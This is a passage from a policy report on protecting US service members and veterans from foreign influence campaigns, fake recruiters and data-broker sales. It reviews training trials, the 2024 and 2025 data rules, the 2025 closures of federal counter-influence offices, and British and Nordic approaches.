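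Of the report's recommendations, platforms came closest to carrying out verification, mostly before the report appeared. A verification mark would have helped a veteran who compared the real VVA page with the impostor, if he knew to look for it. The benefit didn't last on Twitter, which began selling verification marks to subscribers in November 2022 and started removing the old ones in April 2023.

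### Posters and videos

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect elections and computer networks, did respond to VVA. On October 23, 2020, it announced posters and other materials that VVA would pass on to its members (CISA, 2020). The materials gave simple advice, such as checking an outrageous story against a reliable source before sharing it.

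The election was 11 days away, and many Americans had already voted by mail. Goldsmith, who had lost his job at VVA during the pandemic, told Federal News Network that the campaign had started "far too late" to affect the election. He also said that VA had promised to respond to VVA's investigation but had not done so more than a year later. Neither CISA nor VVA seems to have published data on how many veterans saw the posters or whether the posters changed what anyone shared.

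In September 2025 the charity We the Veterans & Military Families launched a newer campaign, Homefront Sentinel, a set of public service announcements about criminals and foreign governments that use generative AI against the military community. Shane (2025) reported in *That's not a real soldier* that every person shown in a still from one video was computer-generated. Using generated people is a good way to show viewers how convincing a fake can be, but it is less useful against romance scammers who steal real soldiers' photographs. The charity's main concerns at the launch were identity theft and financial fraud. No evaluation of the videos appears to be public.

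### Training the armed forces

In a 2017 law, Congress allowed but did not require the Secretary of Defense to train troops and civilian staff every year about Russian attempts to influence and recruit them. Section 589E of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, reproduced in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), required the Pentagon to set up by September 30, 2021 a training programme on foreign influence campaigns aimed at service members, civilian staff and their families. The Pentagon also had to name an official in charge within 30 days and report to the congressional defence committees by October 30, 2021.

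Section 589E doesn't require everyone to take the training or specify how long it should last, so a small course for a few specialists might satisfy the wording. It also doesn't specify how the Pentagon should find out whether the training works, although the same act required it to measure the results of two small pilot programmes on technical skills. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish its report under the section, so outsiders can't easily check what it set up.

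Outside findings suggest that the training never reached the whole force. GAO's *Contested Information Environment* (2023) examined how the Pentagon prepares leaders (lieutenant colonels and above, and the most senior enlisted ranks) for adversaries who distort information. Pentagon guidance didn't specify what such training should contain, and the organisations responsible for it were unsure what to cover. Officials also reported shortages of staff and of realistic simulations. The audit focused more on decisions in military operations than on private messages to soldiers, so it isn't a direct test of section 589E.

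*Information Inoculation*, Bebber's paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, covers the training of ordinary soldiers. Bebber found no universal, mandatory training in how to judge information. The services offered some courses, but usually only to people in certain jobs or to future instructors. Recruits were taught little about foreign influence and nothing about how to resist it. Bebber was arguing for a new programme, which gave him a reason to stress the gaps, but his account fits GAO's later finding that most of the training material it examined was about keeping secrets.

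Some commands have produced their own advice. The Air Force's main cyber command published a guide to recognising propaganda, which MilitarySpot's *Don't be a target* reproduced. In November 2025 the Army's intelligence chief warned more than a million soldiers, civilian employees and relatives that foreign spies were posing as recruiters, consulting firms and think tanks, according to Defense One's *Foreign spies see opportunity in fed workers' uncertainty, Army warns* (2025). This warning describes the kind of approach Korbein Schultz received, so it is probably more useful to an analyst than general advice about false news.

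Congress returned to the subject in December 2025 with a law that tells the Pentagon to require counterintelligence briefings for service members. Its text, in CustomsMobile's *Counterintelligence Briefings for Members of the Armed Forces* (2025), says the briefings must cover how foreign governments and companies approach people for military knowledge, which activities could lead to prosecution, and whom to tell about a suspicious contact. Knowing whom to tell could matter a great deal, because a soldier who reports a flattering message, rather than just deleting it, helps investigators find others who received one.

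### What trials of training have found

People who design this training usually borrow from two kinds of research. Media-literacy training teaches general habits, such as checking who published a story. Inoculation warns people about a manipulation technique and shows them a weak example of it, so they will recognise it later. The idea dates from the Korean War, when the psychologist William McGuire worried that captured Americans had never practised defending their beliefs.

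Supporters of training for troops have tended to call the results strong without saying how large they are. Singer and Johnson (2021), in *The Need to Inoculate Military Servicemembers Against Information Threats*, cited a study in which short videos made even very partisan people less likely to spread false stories. They also cited one in which a game produced "significant and meaningful" reductions in the effect of manipulated information. Bebber summarised several more studies. The published effects are mostly modest and tend to fade.

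Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the tips on spotting false news that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries. In a nationally representative American sample, the tips improved people's ability to tell real headlines from false ones by 26.5 percent. The improvement was smaller but still measurable several weeks later. In an educated Indian sample, the tips improved this ability by 17.5 percent, but the gain disappeared within weeks. They did not improve it in a rural Indian sample.

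The largest inoculation test, which Bebber describes, took place on YouTube. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues bought advertising space for short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, they asked some viewers and a comparison group to identify a technique in a made-up headline. Viewers of the videos answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often, a respectable result for an advertisement that costs a few cents to show. But naming a technique in a quiz soon after watching a video does not show that someone would resist it in a conversation.

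Rakoen Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues used *Bad News*, a game in which players pretend to spread disinformation, to test how long inoculation lasts. Afterwards, players gave false headlines lower reliability ratings than people who had played Tetris did. The effect lasted at least three months in players who were tested repeatedly, but was no longer detectable after two months in those who weren't tested in between. The tests seem to have worked as reminders. This supports Bebber's proposal for regular "booster" sessions, since one annual class would probably not be enough.

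Training can also make people distrust true information. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with *Bad News* and a similar game, and concluded that players became more likely to call any headline false without getting better at telling true from false. Facebook's tips also made people trust real headlines slightly less. Bebber cites a study suggesting that inoculation need not make people reject the truth, but that study simulated people on a computer.

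The difference matters because most messages are genuine. Suppose a veteran receives 200 messages in a month from people and organisations he doesn't know well, and ten are deceptive. If training makes him 10 percentage points more likely to doubt any message, he will catch one more deception and wrongly doubt 19 more genuine messages, possibly including a notice about his disability claim.

None of these trials specifically tested soldiers or veterans, and all of them used news or headlines. The usual advice about checking the publisher doesn't apply when a fake comrade asks about someone's knee surgery.

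Training against phishing is closer to that situation, and its results are discouraging. In a study at UC San Diego Health, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months and trained some of those who fell for them. The trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual computer security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The armed forces rely heavily on such courses.

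The Army could run a better test on its own recruits, who, as Bebber points out, are a captive audience for two to three months. It could give half the training companies a lesson on fake recruiters and fake friends. Six months later, a team posing as a consulting firm could write to all the recruits and count how many reported the contact. If 5 percent would report it without the lesson and 10 percent with it, a trial that assigned soldiers individually would need about 430 in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Army would need somewhat more because it would be assigning whole companies, and soldiers who train together influence each other.

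Such a test would avoid much of the argument about free speech. Singer and Johnson expected critics to accuse the military of telling soldiers what to think, and answered that digital literacy training teaches a skill rather than opinions. CNA, a research organisation that works for the armed forces, likewise said it aimed to help people tell true from false without changing their opinions (CNA 2024). It can be hard to teach the skill without influencing opinions when an instructor uses a political story as the example. Teaching soldiers to report strangers who offer money for reports on Taiwan doesn't have this problem.

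### Limits on selling data

Two federal measures now restrict the data trade that let the Duke team buy soldiers' records for pennies. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act took effect in June 2024, and most of a separate Justice Department rule took effect in April 2025.

| | 2024 law | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by | Federal Trade Commission | Justice Department |
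| Sellers covered | Data brokers | Almost any American person or company |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four, Cuba and Venezuela |
| Smallest sale covered | One person's data | Usually 10,000 people for health or financial data and 1,000 devices for precise location |
| Special treatment of the military | Current service in the armed forces counts as sensitive information | No minimum for sensitive data marketed as concerning current or recent personnel, or for locations at listed government sites |
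| Buyers in other countries | Allowed, unless they are under a listed country's control | Allowed if the contract forbids resale to a listed country |

The rule's special treatment of the military matters most when a dataset is small. Duke's file on the health of 15,000 people was big enough for the ordinary limit to apply, but an operator interested in one base might want only 500 records. Under the rule, a broker that advertises those records as belonging to military personnel can't sell them to a Chinese buyer in any quantity.

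Veterans get less protection than serving personnel. The rule covers former senior officials and "recent" former personnel, meaning those who left within the previous two years. The 2024 law mentions members of the armed forces but not veterans. Both measures protect veterans' health and financial data as they do everyone's, but a list of 100,000 names and email addresses that shows only that the people on it once served may fall outside both measures. Even a plain list of serving soldiers may fall outside the rule, which generally excludes contact details linked only to other contact details. The 2024 law would cover that list because it reveals that the people on it are serving.

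Another gap is that China can buy data through intermediaries. A broker can still sell to a Singaporean company that appears independent, though the 2025 rule requires the broker to get a promise that the buyer won't resell the data to China. A Chinese intelligence service would presumably break that promise or buy through a shell company in Delaware.

The measures still give honest brokers a reason to ask who the customer is, and they expose careless ones to penalties. The brokers in Duke's study often dropped their questions because the answers made little difference. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission wrote to 13 data brokers to remind them of the 2024 law, and noted that some offered products based on whether a person was in the armed forces. The letters imposed no fines, and such products were apparently still on the market more than a year and a half after the law took effect.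 Nobody seems to have repeated Duke's purchases, which would be the most informative test.

Neither measure affects data that foreign agencies have already bought or stolen. A soldier can change his phone number, but his date of birth and his children's names will be as useful to those agencies in ten years as they are now.

### Phones and public posts

The Pentagon has more control over soldiers' phones than over data brokers. In August 2018, it banned the use of location features in operational areas, on both personal and official devices, after a fitness app's public map revealed the outlines of bases abroad. Commanders could decide whether to allow them elsewhere. Since then, Congress has banned TikTok from government devices, and the armed services have turned off the advertising ID on many of their devices.

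These rules probably do more to limit tracking than persuasion. The TikTok ban doesn't cover soldiers' personal phones, where strangers are most likely to message them. The Pentagon also can't forbid relatives to post details such as the day a sailor's ship docked.

The Pentagon mostly relies on reminders to limit what soldiers and families say in public. GAO found a poster that read "Loose tweets sink fleets", adapted from a Second World War slogan. The wartime advice to stay silent works well enough for protecting a ship's position, but not for a widow who needs a support group or a sergeant who has to list his experience on LinkedIn to find a civilian job. Jun Wei Yeo's fake consulting firm received more than 400 résumés because job-seekers are expected to send them.

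### The closures of 2025

Several federal offices used to look for foreign influence campaigns so that soldiers and veterans wouldn't have to spot them alone. The Trump administration closed or cut back four of these offices in its first seven months.

| Office | What it did | What happened | The administration's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated campaigns and exchanged leads with platforms | Closed in February 2025 | To free resources and prevent political abuse of prosecutions |
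| CISA staff who worked on election disinformation | Published advice and helped election officials | On leave from February 2025, followed by cuts | CISA had strayed from its mission |
| State Department counter-influence office | Exposed foreign campaigns abroad | Closed in April 2025 | It had spent taxpayers' money on censoring Americans |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Assessed threats and warned policymakers | Cut and reorganised from August 2025 | It duplicated other intelligence offices |

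The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 because Congress didn't renew its authority, and a State Department office replaced it. Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center partly because it was concerned that foreign governments could use AI in disinformation campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024).

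The administration's argument about speech has some merit, and Republicans on the veterans' committee had made an early version of it in 2020. Foreign personas posing as American veterans write the same things that some real veterans write. "Vets for Trump" posted much the same material under its Macedonian managers as under its American ones. When a federal official reports such an account to a platform, the account may belong to a citizen, and a platform that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case in which two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. It ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had violated the Constitution.

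But this argument is not equally strong against all four offices. It is strongest where officials discussed Americans' posts with platforms, and weak against a centre whose job, according to GAO, was to give policymakers assessments and warnings about Russia, China and Iran, or against posters that advised veterans to think before sharing.

A better argument for cutting the Foreign Malign Influence Center is that other intelligence offices also study foreign propaganda, but the argument is weaker because the administration had already closed some of the overlapping offices. *5 Recent Instances of Foreign Malign Influence Threatening U.S. National Security* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the cut "ill-advised" and pointed to the earlier reductions at the FBI, State and Homeland Security.

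The administration still treats foreign influence as a problem, and its National Security Strategy of December 2025 presents resistance to it as a matter of sovereignty. *How the US Can Fight Foreign Malign Influence* (2026), a column on QOSHE, welcomed the strategy and urged the government to rebuild what it had dismantled. In spring 2026 the State Department told embassies to "take an assertive stance" against anti-American propaganda and covert influence operations, according to FDD (2026). That may help American diplomacy, but embassies address foreign audiences and are not well placed to warn veterans in the United States about a Facebook group.

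It is hard to say how much protection veterans lost, because nobody measured how much they had. The FBI task force had a better relationship with platforms than the agents who handled ordinary fraud. Those agents told the House committee that they heard from platforms only irregularly and relied on reports from victims. Closing the task force therefore removed the better of the bureau's two channels to platforms. But even when all these offices were open, the VVA impostor stayed on Facebook until journalists took an interest, and VVA needed months of public pressure to get a set of posters.

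The closures also seem to have affected work against mass propaganda more than work against spying. In July 2025, five months after the task force closed, the Justice Department charged two people with seeking recruits in the Navy. The Wei case also continued to sentencing. American intelligence still noticed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026, but it has become less clear who is responsible for telling the public, or a veterans' organisation, about a campaign while it is under way.

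### Britain and the Nordic countries

Britain has concentrated on fake recruiters who approach people privately online. In 2021 its security services launched *Think Before You Link*, a campaign that teaches officials and others with access to secrets to recognise and report fake recruiters on professional networking sites. They said at the time that fake profiles had approached at least 10,000 British people in five years. In 2023 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, estimated that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 British people online.

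These are among the few published estimates of how many people receive such messages, though they include civilians and don't show how many people replied. The increase could mean that more people were approached or that more of them reported it, as they would if the campaign worked. The campaign's advice is specific enough to act on. An American soldier who had learned the same signs might have grown suspicious of the consultant who gave Schultz an easy assignment and then asked for more.

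Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, a civilian body that opened in its present form in 2022, serves the whole population. It identifies foreign influence campaigns, trains other public bodies and advises the public on how to avoid deception. It deals with foreign actors and does not intervene in Swedes' own political debate. This limit partly addresses the American objection about speech, although a foreign operator posing as a Swede creates the same difficulty as one posing as an American veteran.

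Singer and Johnson noted that Sweden had a manual on countering influence as early as the 1980s and that Finland later adopted it. They thought it "no coincidence" that the region now handles online threats so well. The manual may have helped, but Nordic countries also have well-funded schools, high trust in government and languages that foreigners find hard to write, and a comparison between countries can't isolate the manual's effect. The language barrier also offers much less protection now that language models can write in those languages.

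Finland and Sweden conscript young people, so a lesson in basic training reaches many future civilians as well as soldiers. The United States would struggle to copy this advantage. The same lesson there would reach a much smaller share of the population, and it would come decades too late for Vietnam veterans.

Military educators in several allied countries are still working out what to teach. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a five-stage course for officers that begins with their own biases and emotional reactions and ends with leading others under psychological attack. The proposal draws on a multinational project on cognitive warfare (attempts to influence how an opponent thinks). The course doesn't exist yet, so it is untested.
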